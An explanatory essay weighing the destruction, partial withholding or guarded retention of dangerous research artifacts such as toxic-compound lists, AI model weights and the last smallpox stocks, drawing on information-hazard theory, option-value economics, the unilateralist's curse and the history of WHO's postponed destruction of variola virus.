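# Destroying, withholding or safeguarding dangerous research: which makes the world safer?

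## What is a dangerous research artifact, and what can be done with one?

A research artifact is anything research produces that somebody can use again, such as a sample in a freezer, a data set, a written method, a design or a trained AI model. Most are useful or at least harmless, but a few could help someone kill large numbers of people. Whoever holds one of those has to decide whether to destroy it, publish all or part of it, or keep it under guard. Virologists, weapons designers and AI companies have all faced that decision and have made different choices.

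In 2020, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, received an invitation to speak at a conference on chemical and biological weapons. The invitation led its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, to test whether the software they used to look for medicines could also list poisons. It listed thousands. The result made both of them uncomfortable, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, and they wondered whether running the program at all had crossed an ethical line. They did not refine the list or test anything on it. They kept it "under lock and key", in the words of *Six Hours, 40,000 Compounds, and Two Recent Publications on Dual Use*, and in 2022 they published a commentary telling other scientists that this was possible. In the commentary, Urbina and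 colleagues wrote that they could easily erase the molecules, but "we cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them".

How far that holds for other artifacts depends on what they are made of.

### Four kinds of artifact

Physical material means samples, cultures and stocks, such as the last known stocks of variola virus, which causes smallpox. Copying material takes a laboratory and trained people, and every copy is in a particular place, so material is the easiest kind of artifact to guard and to destroy. An inspector can watch a vial being sterilised but cannot certify that there was never a second vial in another freezer. Even destroying every sample no longer guarantees that the material is gone for good, because it can be rebuilt from recorded information. *Horsepox* (Coyne, 2018) introduces a debate over one such case. Early in 2018, three researchers described how they had rebuilt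 the horsepox virus, which nobody had detected in the wild since the mid-1980s.

Recorded information includes papers, data sets, designs and genetic sequences. Copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, and the copy is just as good. Someone who deletes a file therefore knows that this file is gone, but checking that no other copies exist is almost impossible. Whether other people can recreate the contents depends on how hard the discovery was and who is trying.

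Research teams produce tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that documents do not capture. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that the scientific literature seldom conveys it and that it may be an important barrier to misuse. Speaking to Scientific American about the drug company's list, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, said past weapons programmes have repeatedly shown that what looks possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Skill spreads slowly, mostly between people who work side by side, and nobody can destroy it by order. It fades when a team scatters and stops practising, and a new team then has to rebuild it by trial and error. Even when outsiders can see that a laboratory has closed, they cannot see what its former staff still know how to do.

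Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Weights are as easy to copy as any other file, but most people could not afford to recreate them. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred experts. A model can also help its user acquire a skill by answering questions and correcting mistakes along the way, which a manual can't do. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. If models do give such help, they weaken the barrier that tacit knowledge creates.

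Nobody outside a company can confirm that it has deleted a model, since a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of model weights being stolen, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers.

### Four courses, and which of them a holder can undo

Destruction means deliberately eliminating every known copy of an artifact to prevent anyone from recovering it, though unknown copies may survive. Partial withholding means releasing a result or a model with its dangerous parts removed, delayed or open only to approved users. The dispute over two papers on H5N1 bird flu, which began in 2011, was largely about this option, and AI companies now use it often. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes a limited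 release of Gemini 4 Argon, and Anthropic had earlier held Claude Mythos Preview back from the general public. Secured retention means keeping an artifact unpublished and under guard, with recorded access and a stated purpose. This requires more than a decision not to release it. AFP's *OpenAI cancels release of newest model due to safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided against releasing a finished model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed internal safety tests. That decision by itself did not determine who could still access the weights. The remaining option is ordinary publication.

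| Course | Can the holder undo it? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | No. Nobody can recall the copies. | Anyone may misuse it, at any later date. |
| Withhold in part | Only in one direction. The holder can release the rest later but cannot take back what is out. | Others may work out or leak the missing part. |
| Keep under guard | Yes. The holder can still publish or destroy. | Loss, theft or misuse by insiders, for as long as the store exists. |
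| Destroy | Not if it worked. Someone would have to make the artifact again. | A forgotten copy survives, or somebody else rebuilds it. |

Releasing an AI model becomes irreversible once its weights are public. Bengio and colleagues describe increasing levels of access. At the lowest, nobody outside the company can use the model. At higher levels, people can use it through an app, then connect their own software to it, then adjust it for their own purposes on the company's machines. The company can still withdraw access at any of these levels. It loses that control with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Hosting sites can take the files down, which stops casual users, but nobody can recall the copies on other people's computers, and users can strip out the developer's safeguards. Open weights also let researchers with little money study models they could never have trained.

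Successful destruction is just as final, but the holder usually can't tell whether it succeeded. The holder always loses the artifact and any vaccine research or safety testing that needed it, but safety improves only if no other copies exist and nobody makes a new one.

Retention is tempting because it avoids both of these final steps, but the risk of theft accumulates over time. If a store had a one per cent chance of theft each year (a figure chosen only for illustration), the chance of at least one theft over fifty years would be about 39 per cent. A theft also takes the choice away from the holder, and the result is worse than publication because the thief has the artifact while the people who might build defences do not.

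### How true information does harm

Guards and locks suit things that stay in one place, but information often spreads. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) is the standard catalogue of the harms that can result. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information, or from the possibility that it will spread. Bostrom leaves out false information, though it can also cause harm.

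The catalogue sorts these hazards in two ways, one of which is by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea from which a well-prepared developer can work out the details. Sometimes just showing that something is possible helps enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a fact that was already public. There are countless ways of doing harm, and pointing to an effective one shortens an adversary's search. The other three modes matter less in a laboratory. They are the template hazard (people imitate a bad model), the signalling hazard (an action reveals something about the person who takes it) and the evocation hazard (a vivid account stirs up states of mind that a dry one would not).

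Bostrom's other classification groups hazards by the harm they do. Its six families are adversarial risks, risks to social organisation and markets, risks of irrationality and error, risks to valuable states and activities, risks from information technology systems, and risks from development. They range from spoiled film endings to nuclear war, and two entries are most relevant to dangerous research. In an enemy hazard, an opponent grows stronger by learning what we know. In a development hazard, progress in a field produces capabilities that do damage regardless of who the current rivals are. Bostrom's example is the physics that led to Hiroshima, much of which was done by people who had entered the field for the joy of discovery.

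Destroying research achieves less than people hope, partly because information spreads in several ways. Deleting a file removes a data hazard if no other copy exists, but it does nothing about an idea that people have already heard. A conspicuous deletion may also add an attention hazard, because an adversary who notices it can infer that the information is worth having. Bostrom cites *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals withheld the data but disclosed the idea because it thought other chemists needed the warning.

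Bostrom lists the harms without weighing them against the benefits of openness. Lewis and colleagues try to weigh the two for biology. They argue that no "bright lines" separate information that could only do harm from information that is safe to share. For example, a benign finding about how a common drug works might help someone defeat the drug, and an alarming finding might prompt somebody to prepare a defence in time.

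The danger also depends on who has the information. A fact that is hazardous in the hands of a hostile state may be harmless in those of a terrorist who lacks the money, equipment and skill to act on it. Easily discovered facts can circulate if the likely adversaries are few and sophisticated, because those adversaries have them already or soon will. If they are many and unskilled, even an easy insight may be one that most of them would never have reached on their own. Lewis and colleagues offer rules of thumb rather than a boundary. They advise asking how much the information adds to what is already available, worrying most about the hardest missing step, expecting the hazard to change as techniques get cheaper, and treating doubt about its size as a reason for caution.

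Caution can also backfire. In 2013 researchers reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. This left very few groups able to work on a remedy or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received the organism, they found that an existing antitoxin worked. Openness can do harm too, as when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol. Japan took this as a sign that they thought such weapons useful, and went on to develop and use them.

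### Where regulators draw the line

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Since that describes a great deal of science, US policy picks out a subset, "dual-use research of concern": life sciences work that one can reasonably expect to yield something people could misuse, with little or no modification, to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, applies the same test to information. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) trace the phrase "dual use dilemma" to a 2004 report by the US National Research Council and judge that the label has failed to mark out the work that needs extra scrutiny. Sam Weiss Evans argues in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published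 in Issues in Science and Technology, that all research is dual-use and that oversight built on lists of known pathogens concentrates on areas where officials already expect trouble. Evans is probably right about the lists, but a category that includes all research doesn't help anyone decide which stored samples to worry about.

Gain-of-function research is a narrower and more controversial term. It means experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, which plenty of uncontroversial biology does. The disputed experiments make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. In July 2026 the US government moved to end federal funding for them, as CIDRAP reported in *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy bars seven categories of work, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the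 controversy. These include reviving extinct pathogens and research on "mirror life", meaning engineered microbes whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, said the policy could turn out either too loose or too tight. There is already some evidence that it is too tight. Forty projects that funders suspended in 2025 remain suspended, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and which doctors can treat.

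### Not making the artifact at all

The American policy relies on a fifth course, which is to leave the artifact unmade so that there is nothing to guard or leak. Bostrom counts this among the gentler responses to an information hazard, because a society that does not want to censor can instead invest less in finding certain things out. He also gives a strategic argument for it. Suppose a country is far ahead of its rivals in weaponry but can keep secrets only about one generation beyond the rivals' own level. Each new generation of weapons it invents soon helps the rivals advance too, so its lead stays the same while the weapons become more dangerous. The country would have done better to develop them slowly.

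AI developers can apply the same idea to part of a model by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI did this with biosecurity knowledge for the open-weight model it released in 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which such filtering resisted later tampering ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though the model may also lose some useful abilities.

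This course is available only before the work is done, while nobody knows the result, has practised the technique or can report that it succeeds. Afterwards the holder can burn the samples and wipe the disks, but that can at best eliminate every copy. The researchers and the people they told will still remember what was done.

The obvious remedy is to judge the danger in advance. Lewis and colleagues recommend this, but concede that in many cases nobody could have foreseen the hazard. Their mousepox case shows that people can disagree even in hindsight about whether a hazard was foreseeable. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed even vaccinated mice. The result caused alarm because mousepox is related to smallpox. Another group at the same institution argued that anyone could have predicted the result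 and that nobody should have attempted the work. Other experts thought the paper was useful because it showed that a vaccine alone would not be enough and prompted work on drugs. There were also stories of researchers elsewhere quietly destroying virus stocks after a surprising result, though nobody knows how many did so or whether it helped.

RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* deals with unexpected hazards by having researchers assess a project when they propose it, again before its midpoint and once more at the end. In rare, extreme cases, the organisation halts the work. This catches some projects before the deadline has passed, but it would not obviously have caught Ekins and Urbina, who had worked for years on predicting toxicity and wrote of its misuse that "the thought had never previously struck us".

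*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who believe the gap between AI's power and human control of it is widening dangerously fast. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), employees are debating three options: keeping future frontier models for internal use, selling narrower products with limited outside access, or no longer training more powerful models at all. None of these options involves deleting existing models. Even if the companies stopped training more powerful ones, they would still have to decide what to do with those they have.

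## How can destroying be weighed against keeping?

Destroying an artifact removes the risk that somebody steals it. How much safety this adds depends on whether the thief could have got the same thing elsewhere, and the gain has to be weighed against what the holder gives up. No one has good figures for any of this, so the numbers below are invented only to show how the considerations fit together.

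### How much safety destruction adds

Let s be the yearly rate at which a guarded artifact reaches an adversary through theft or a leak. Let r be the yearly rate at which the adversary gets a substitute, meaning another route to the same capability, such as independent rediscovery or a rival's product. Assume both rates are constant and neither affects the other.

The chance that the artifact stays in its store for T years is then e^(-sT), where e is about 2.718. This is roughly what you get by multiplying (1 - s) by itself T times. In the same way, the chance that the adversary finds no substitute in T years is e^(-rT). If the holder keeps the artifact, the adversary stays without the capability only if the store holds and no substitute turns up, which has probability e^(-rT) × e^(-sT). If the holder destroys it, only the substitute matters and the probability is e^(-rT). Destruction therefore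 lowers the chance that the adversary has the capability by year T by

e^(-rT) × (1 - e^(-sT)).

The part in brackets is the chance that the store would have leaked. The part before it is the chance that the adversary had found no other way, so the leak would have mattered. The results below assume an escape rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a horizon of 20 years.

| Substitute rate r, per year | Adversary has it by year 20 if the holder keeps it | If the holder destroys it | Gain from destroying |
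|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.52% | 0% | 9.5 points |
| 5% | 66.71% | 63.21% | 3.5 points |
| 20% | 98.34% | 98.17% | 0.2 points |

The guards are equally good in all three rows, but the gain from destroying the artifact shrinks by a factor of more than fifty. Destruction protects most when nobody else can rebuild it. At a substitute rate of 20 per cent, the adversary waits five years on average if the holder destroys the artifact, and about six weeks less if the holder keeps it.

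The gain from destroying also depends on the time horizon. If no substitute is possible, it keeps growing and reaches 22 points after 50 years. At a substitute rate of 5 per cent, the gain peaks after about 19 years and then declines, because by then the adversary would probably have succeeded anyway.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same exponential form for AI models, and its stated assumptions include constant rates and independence. Either assumption can fail. Substitutes usually become easier to get as techniques get cheaper, so r tends to rise. A conspicuous destruction may also raise r through the attention hazard it creates. Forgotten copies are easier to include in the model. Destruction doesn't remove them, so their escape rate adds to r, as does the escape rate of any store that belongs to somebody else.

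The formula needs a bigger correction for viruses because it counts only what an adversary can do. Unlike a weapons design in a safe, a virus can escape the laboratory by infecting a worker, and it then does its damage whether or not anyone else could have built it. If the whole 0.5 per cent came from such accidents, destroying the virus would remove a 9.5 per cent chance of an outbreak in every row of the table.

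The holder also has to weigh the value of the artifact's legitimate uses. Suppose that an adversary who gets the artifact does a fixed amount of harm, once. If there are no substitutes, destroying the artifact is better when those uses are worth less than 9.5 per cent of that harm. At a substitute rate of 20 per cent, they would have to be worth less than 0.2 per cent of it. A likely substitute probably also makes the uses more valuable, because people who expect an adversary to get the capability will want the artifact for building defences.

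### The value of deciding later

Holders seldom know whether anyone will need the artifact in ten years. Economists developed a way to handle this kind of uncertainty when they studied the preservation of wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) introduced what economists now call quasi-option value, the extra value a reversible choice has because it lets people decide later with better information. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy some of the city's public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average take the irreversible step more often than they should, even if they are indifferent to risk. In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) concedes that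 this practice "may seem irrational" but adds that generations of cost-benefit analysts, including Fisher, have followed it.

It is a mistake to settle a later decision today, because somebody who waits can see how things turned out before choosing. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, lists three conditions that must be present for waiting to matter: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more.

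In another example with invented numbers, destroying the artifact now is worth 0. Keeping it for one period subtracts 1, and keeping it permanently after that subtracts a further 4. There is a 30 per cent chance that researchers turn out to need it, in which case it is worth 10.

| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy now | | 0 |
| Keep for good | -1 - 4 + 0.3 × 10 | -2 |
| Keep for one period, learn whether anyone needs it, then decide | -1 + 0.3 × (10 - 4) | +0.8 |
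| Keep for one period, learn nothing, then decide | -1 + 0 (destroying beats keeping on at -4 + 3) | -1 |

A holder who sees only two choices, destroying the artifact now or keeping it permanently, will destroy it, since 0 is better than -2. But a holder who can wait to find out whether the artifact will be needed should wait, because that holder takes on the further 4 only in the 30 per cent of cases where the artifact is worth having, and destroys it in the rest. Keeping it permanently makes sense only if the chance of need is above one half, while keeping it for one period to find out makes sense if the chance is above one in six.

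Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting if the decider expects to learn, minus the value of waiting if the decider does not. Here that is 0.8 - (-1), or 1.8. Traeger separates this from the option value that investment theorists use, which is the value of the best plan that allows for waiting and learning (0.8) minus the value of the best choice between now and never (0), or 0.8. Information is worth 1.8 to a holder who is going to wait anyway, but waiting beats immediate destruction by only 0.8, so citing 1.8 as the case for keeping the artifact overstates that case.

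Destroying at once can be the better choice even though quasi-option value is never negative, since a decider is free to ignore useless information. If the first period of guarding reduces value by 2 instead of 1, the quasi-option value is still 1.8, but waiting is now worth -0.2, so the holder should destroy immediately. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, made this point against a critic who had confused the value of the information with the net benefit of preservation. They cite the original 1974 paper, in which Arrow and Fisher wrote that an action's being irreversible "does not mean that it should not be undertaken". They agree with the critic that quasi-option value is a result of a proper analysis rather than a separate input, so a committee that has already counted the chance to learn cannot then add a bonus for flexibility.

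### Where the case for waiting gives out

Suppose the period ends and nobody has learned anything. The 1 already spent cannot be recovered, the chance of need is still 30 per cent, and the next period offers the same prospect of an answer. The sum again comes to +0.8, so the holder waits again. After ten rounds the guarding has cost 10, which is the most the artifact could have been worth. The repeated postponements over the smallpox stocks suggest that this can happen in practice.

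Strictly, the theory does not justify postponing destruction indefinitely. If each period has only some chance of bringing the answer, keeping the artifact for one more period is worthwhile only when that chance is above five in nine, about 56 per cent. With a chance that high, five periods in a row would pass without an answer less than 2 per cent of the time. A holder who has postponed five times on the same promise should therefore stop believing it and destroy the artifact. The problem is that some holders renew their hopes at every meeting. Writing down in advance what finding would count as an answer would help.

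The choice is harder when the uncertainty never clears up. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, models a society deciding when to pay for a permanent cut in pollution. The society keeps learning about the damage but is never certain how large it will be. The more uncertain the future, the worse the damage has to look before acting is the right choice. Similarly, if new diseases and techniques keep raising questions about an old virus, its holder could keep it for a very long time without making an obvious mistake at any one meeting.

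This reasoning assumes that waiting brings knowledge. Fisher says the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker learns in the meantime. Fisher and Hanemann add that the source of the knowledge matters. An oil company may be unable to find out whether there is oil off the California coast without drilling some wells, and if only the irreversible step brings the answer, the case for taking at least part of that step gets stronger. This is probably rare with dangerous research, since about the only thing a holder learns by destroying it is whether other holders will follow.

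The more common difficulty is that researchers have to grow the virus or run the model to learn from it, which raises the risk of escape. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI development, accounts for this risk by subtracting the hazard people face during a learning period from the later hazard that the period removes. It also accounts for knowledge becoming outdated. In one of its settings, existing knowledge loses half its value with each unit of growth in AI capability. Learning early protects people for longer, but more of the knowledge's value is lost over that time, and learning first is not always best. What researchers learn from a stored AI model may also become outdated as its successors come to differ from it. A sample of variola virus does not have that problem, though the laboratory methods used to study it change.

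Suppose the expected loss of 1 from keeping for the first period is all risk, a 0.5 per cent chance of an escape that does 200 units of harm. Quasi-option value is calculated from averages and does not depend on risk aversion, so this small chance of disaster counts the same as a certain loss of 1. If an escape would instead do 400 units of harm, the expected loss from keeping doubles, to 2 for the first period and 8 after that. The value of the plan to wait and learn then falls from +0.8 to -1.4, and the holder should destroy now. Nobody can estimate the harm from an escaped pathogen to within a factor of two, so the model cannot settle a case in which most of the danger lies in a rare catastrophe.

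An escape, like destruction, cannot be undone. Pindyck describes the same conflict in environmental policy, where unrecoverable spending on pollution controls is a reason to wait and lasting damage to nature is a reason to act now. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006) offers regulators two rules for such problems. When they know little about the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. When catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. The two rules can conflict for a dangerous store, because keeping the artifact preserves an option while destroying it guards against the worst escape. But destruction has its own worst case, in which a disease breaks out after the stock that would have helped researchers fight it is gone. Sunstein warns that irreversible harms sometimes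 lie on every side, and that removing one worst case may cause more serious problems than it solves. So a possible catastrophe on one side can't settle the choice until it has been compared with the one on the other.

### The case for binding oneself

The freedom to choose later is harmless at worst only if the later decider wants the same things as the present one and is free to act on them. Company boards and governments change, and a ministry may order a company to hand over what it has. Suppose that in the worked example the artifact might pass, during the wait, to somebody who would use it and do 20 units of harm. If the chance of that is above about 3.7 per cent, waiting is worth less than destroying the artifact now.

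The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of why someone might want fewer choices. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". A house might be worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. If the buyer just refuses to go higher, the seller has no reason to believe it. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying more would now leave the buyer worse off than not buying, so the seller can either take the $16,000 or lose the sale.

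Destroying an artifact is a commitment of this kind that is very hard to call off, because afterwards nobody can tempt the holder to use it, force the holder to give it up or steal it. Promises are weaker because they can be cancelled. Schelling points out that the seller could pay the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a company's pledge to keep a model locked away lasts only until a later board votes to drop it.

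However, the other side must be able to see and understand the commitment. Otherwise, Schelling calls it "a needless surrender of flexibility". Outsiders can seldom verify that every copy of a research artifact is gone, so a burglar who doubts it may still break in, although he will leave with nothing. Someone bent on coercion can also target the people who made the artifact. If they could remake it within a year, destroying it binds the holder for a year at most. Commitment is therefore worth most when rebuilding is very hard, which is also when the escape-and-substitute model favours destruction.

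The house sale also differs in that the buyer profits from the bet because the seller gives way. A holder who destroys alone gets nothing in return unless the other holders have agreed to do the same, and without that agreement has given up the best means of persuading them. Destruction also binds wise successors as firmly as reckless ones. The choice between quasi-option value and commitment therefore depends largely on what the holder expects of those successors. It is better to leave them the choice if they are likely to know more and want the same things, but their knowing more is no reassurance if the holder fears what kind of people they will be.

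### One can publish, but all must destroy

Many dangerous artifacts have several holders. Any one holder can make the artifact permanently public by publishing it, but it is eliminated only if all of them destroy their copies.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, model a group in which everyone wants the common good and any one member can act alone. Each person estimates the value of an action, with an error that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose that publishing a result is harmful, with a value of -1, and that the errors have a standard deviation of 1. If one person holds the result, they will mistakenly publish it about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person publishes rises to about 50 per cent with four holders and 97 per cent with twenty.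 The risk rises even if nobody is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic holder determines whether the result is published.

Bostrom and colleagues include the hydrogen bomb among their historical cases. Its mechanism was one of the best-kept scientific secrets until the late 1970s. Only four governments are thought to have known it, and each had decided not to reveal it. Then staff at the *Progressive* magazine, who believed that secrecy left nuclear policy to a security elite, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this did harm. The case does show that a count of the people who could publish a secret should include those who could work it out for themselves.

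The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when an action needs everyone to take part. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse god Baldr, who would have been released from the underworld if everything in the world had wept for him, but one giantess refused. If joint destruction is really worth +1 and four holders each judge its value independently, there is again about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of them will think it a mistake and keep a copy. Well-meaning holders will therefore publish research too often and too rarely succeed in destroying it together.

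This depends on the number of copies as well as the number of people. If six people have the key to the only freezer, any one of them can destroy the stock, so the curse leads to too much destruction. The researchers who reportedly destroyed virus stocks quietly after a surprising result would have been in that position.

Holders can correct for the unilateralist's curse in three ways. They can pool their evidence, although sharing an information hazard may itself be dangerous. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting alone. A holder should ask what the action is worth if everyone else has considered it and declined, because only then does acting alone change the outcome. In a version of the model where actions are as likely to be good as bad, one of two holders should act only if the estimated value is above 0.54, and one of four only if it is above 1. Finally, they can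 leave the decision to the group, by a vote or through an institution. American microbiologists did something close to this in 1974, when they stopped recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause lasted until scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

One objection is that lone dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, defends the dissenters and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successful mavericks may be easier to remember than failed ones. But they also suggest that past scholars may have deferred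 to authority far too much, in which case the curse would have pushed them in a useful direction. The case for acting alone seems stronger for government secrets, where the insiders voting may have something to hide, than for a pathogen that everyone involved would like to contain.

Voting works less well for destruction than for publication. Bostrom and colleagues imagine five nations deciding on a climate project. Four will accept the result of a vote, but the fifth intends to go ahead regardless, and they ask whether it should have a vote. Suppose the five nations hold stocks of the same virus, each stock has a 0.5 per cent chance of theft a year, and nobody can recreate the virus. If all five keep their stocks, the chance of at least one theft over twenty years is about 39 per cent. If only the fifth keeps its stock, the chance falls to 9.5 per cent, but the world's only stock is then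 held by the nation that would not be bound by the vote.

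## Why do the last smallpox stocks still exist?

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last person to catch it naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in May 1980. Two government laboratories still keep frozen stocks of the virus, which would be infectious if thawed correctly. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta, and the other is VECTOR, a Russian state research centre in Koltsovo, near Novosibirsk. In 1996 WHO's member states set a date for destroying both collections, and they have been postponing it ever since.

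The official reason for the delay in destroying the stocks is unfinished research. This is partly true, but the list of work still to be done has changed several times, and the stocks have been kept each time. A simpler explanation is that the two countries with the virus want to keep it, and nobody else can make them give it up.

### From many laboratories to two

When natural smallpox ended, laboratories in several countries still had variola virus. One was at the University of Birmingham in England. Janet Parker, a medical photographer, worked on the floor above it. She caught smallpox in August 1978 and died the following month, the last person known to have died of it. Her mother also caught the disease but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had come from the laboratory, though people still dispute how it reached Parker.

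Her death was a strong argument for having fewer such laboratories. *Smallpox Still Haunts Scientists* recounts that in 1980 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting where WHO's member states make decisions, called for the destruction of all variola virus outside two centres. By 1983 the known specimens were in one American and one Soviet laboratory. The Soviet collection moved from Moscow to Koltsovo in 1994.

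A WHO expert committee recommended in 1986 that these last stocks be destroyed too. Its deadline was the end of 1993, according to the timeline in the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024). Scientists wanted a permanent record of the virus first, and by 1994 they had the full genome of one strain. That was a sensible precaution, but it later weakened the plan, because a published genome remains available after the samples are destroyed. The committee repeated its advice in 1994, according to *Modulating Vaccinia Virus Immunomodulators to Improve Immunological Memory*. The World Health Assembly adopted the recommendation in 1996 and set the date for 30 June 1999.

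### The postponements

In May 1999, weeks before the deadline, the Assembly let both laboratories keep their stocks until 2002. By then, the US Institute of Medicine had reported that live virus was essential for finding antiviral drugs. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme who had defected to the United States, had also described how the programme produced smallpox as a weapon. It was therefore no longer safe to assume that the two laboratories held all the remaining virus. The Assembly created an Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research to oversee every experiment with the live virus.

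By May 2002 the research was clearly not going to finish that year. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised "further, temporary, retention" of the stocks until the research had reached its goals. The Assembly had replaced a date with a condition, and it largely left the people who ran and reviewed the research to judge whether that condition was met. In 2005 the Assembly again decided not to destroy the stocks yet, as Tanne reported in *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus* (2005).

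The argument turned bitter in 2006. Namibia, speaking for 46 African countries, proposed destroying the stocks by June 2010, which would have left time to finish the current research. The United States and Russia opposed this, and the Americans offered only a "major review" in 2010. Some diplomats described the mood as "ugly" at times, according to a report by the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons (CIDRAP News, 2006). The chair of the working group told Reuters that the talks had continued in front of the elevator and even in the restroom. In 2007 the Assembly agreed to a review, as the Americans had proposed, and told WHO to inspect both laboratories every two years.

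The review was ready for the 2011 Assembly. The United States and Russia wanted another five years and got three, according to The Register's *US and Russian smallpox stocks spared the chop* (2011). The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that Iran led the opposition. Everyone again agreed that the virus should eventually be destroyed. The discussion resumed in 2014 but produced no date for destruction. In 2016 the Assembly asked the advisory committee to reassess what the live virus was needed for and postponed the main debate to 2019, when again no date was set.

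In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, with a review planned for 2029 or sooner, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. WHO's progress report for the 2025 Assembly puts this more softly, saying that member states "noted" that the research had helped in mpox emergencies and that work on countermeasures should continue. On either account, the 2024 Assembly approved of keeping the virus for a purpose, whereas earlier Assemblies had said they wanted it destroyed but postponed doing so. As of June 2026, WHO's page on the committee listed no later decision, and its newest meeting report was from November 2024.

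### The case for destroying them

Most of the pressure to destroy the stocks has come from governments that hold none and from health campaigners such as the People's Health Movement, an international network. D. A. Henderson, who led the eradication campaign, also supported destruction.

Their first worry is an accident or a theft. Countries stopped routine smallpox vaccination decades ago, so an escape like the one in Birmingham would now reach a population with very little immunity. In 2006 the African countries said they were concerned about the safety and security of the stocks. They shared the risk of an escape but had little say in the decision and would probably receive vaccine late, which is also why they wanted a more representative advisory committee.

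Large outbreaks of mpox, a milder relative of smallpox, have made this complaint about fairness harder to dismiss since 2022. US regulators approved a newer smallpox vaccine, MVA-BN, for both diseases in 2019. WHO did not prequalify it until September 2024, when the Democratic Republic of the Congo was reporting around 2,000 suspected mpox cases a week. Prequalification helps poorer countries obtain a vaccine through UN agencies. The advisory committee itself said that the world had failed to share countermeasures fairly during the global outbreak.

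There is also a moral argument for destruction. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* (2011) warned that terrorists or hostile states might cite the American and Russian stocks to justify their own arsenals, and said that the two countries had "lost the moral high ground". This is hard to test. A government that wants smallpox as a weapon probably doesn't need an excuse, although the stocks do make it awkward for their owners to demand restraint from others. The article adds that once the official stocks are gone, the world will know that any new case is deliberate. That goes too far, since a forgotten vial could also infect someone, but destruction would still help investigators by ruling out two laboratories as the source.

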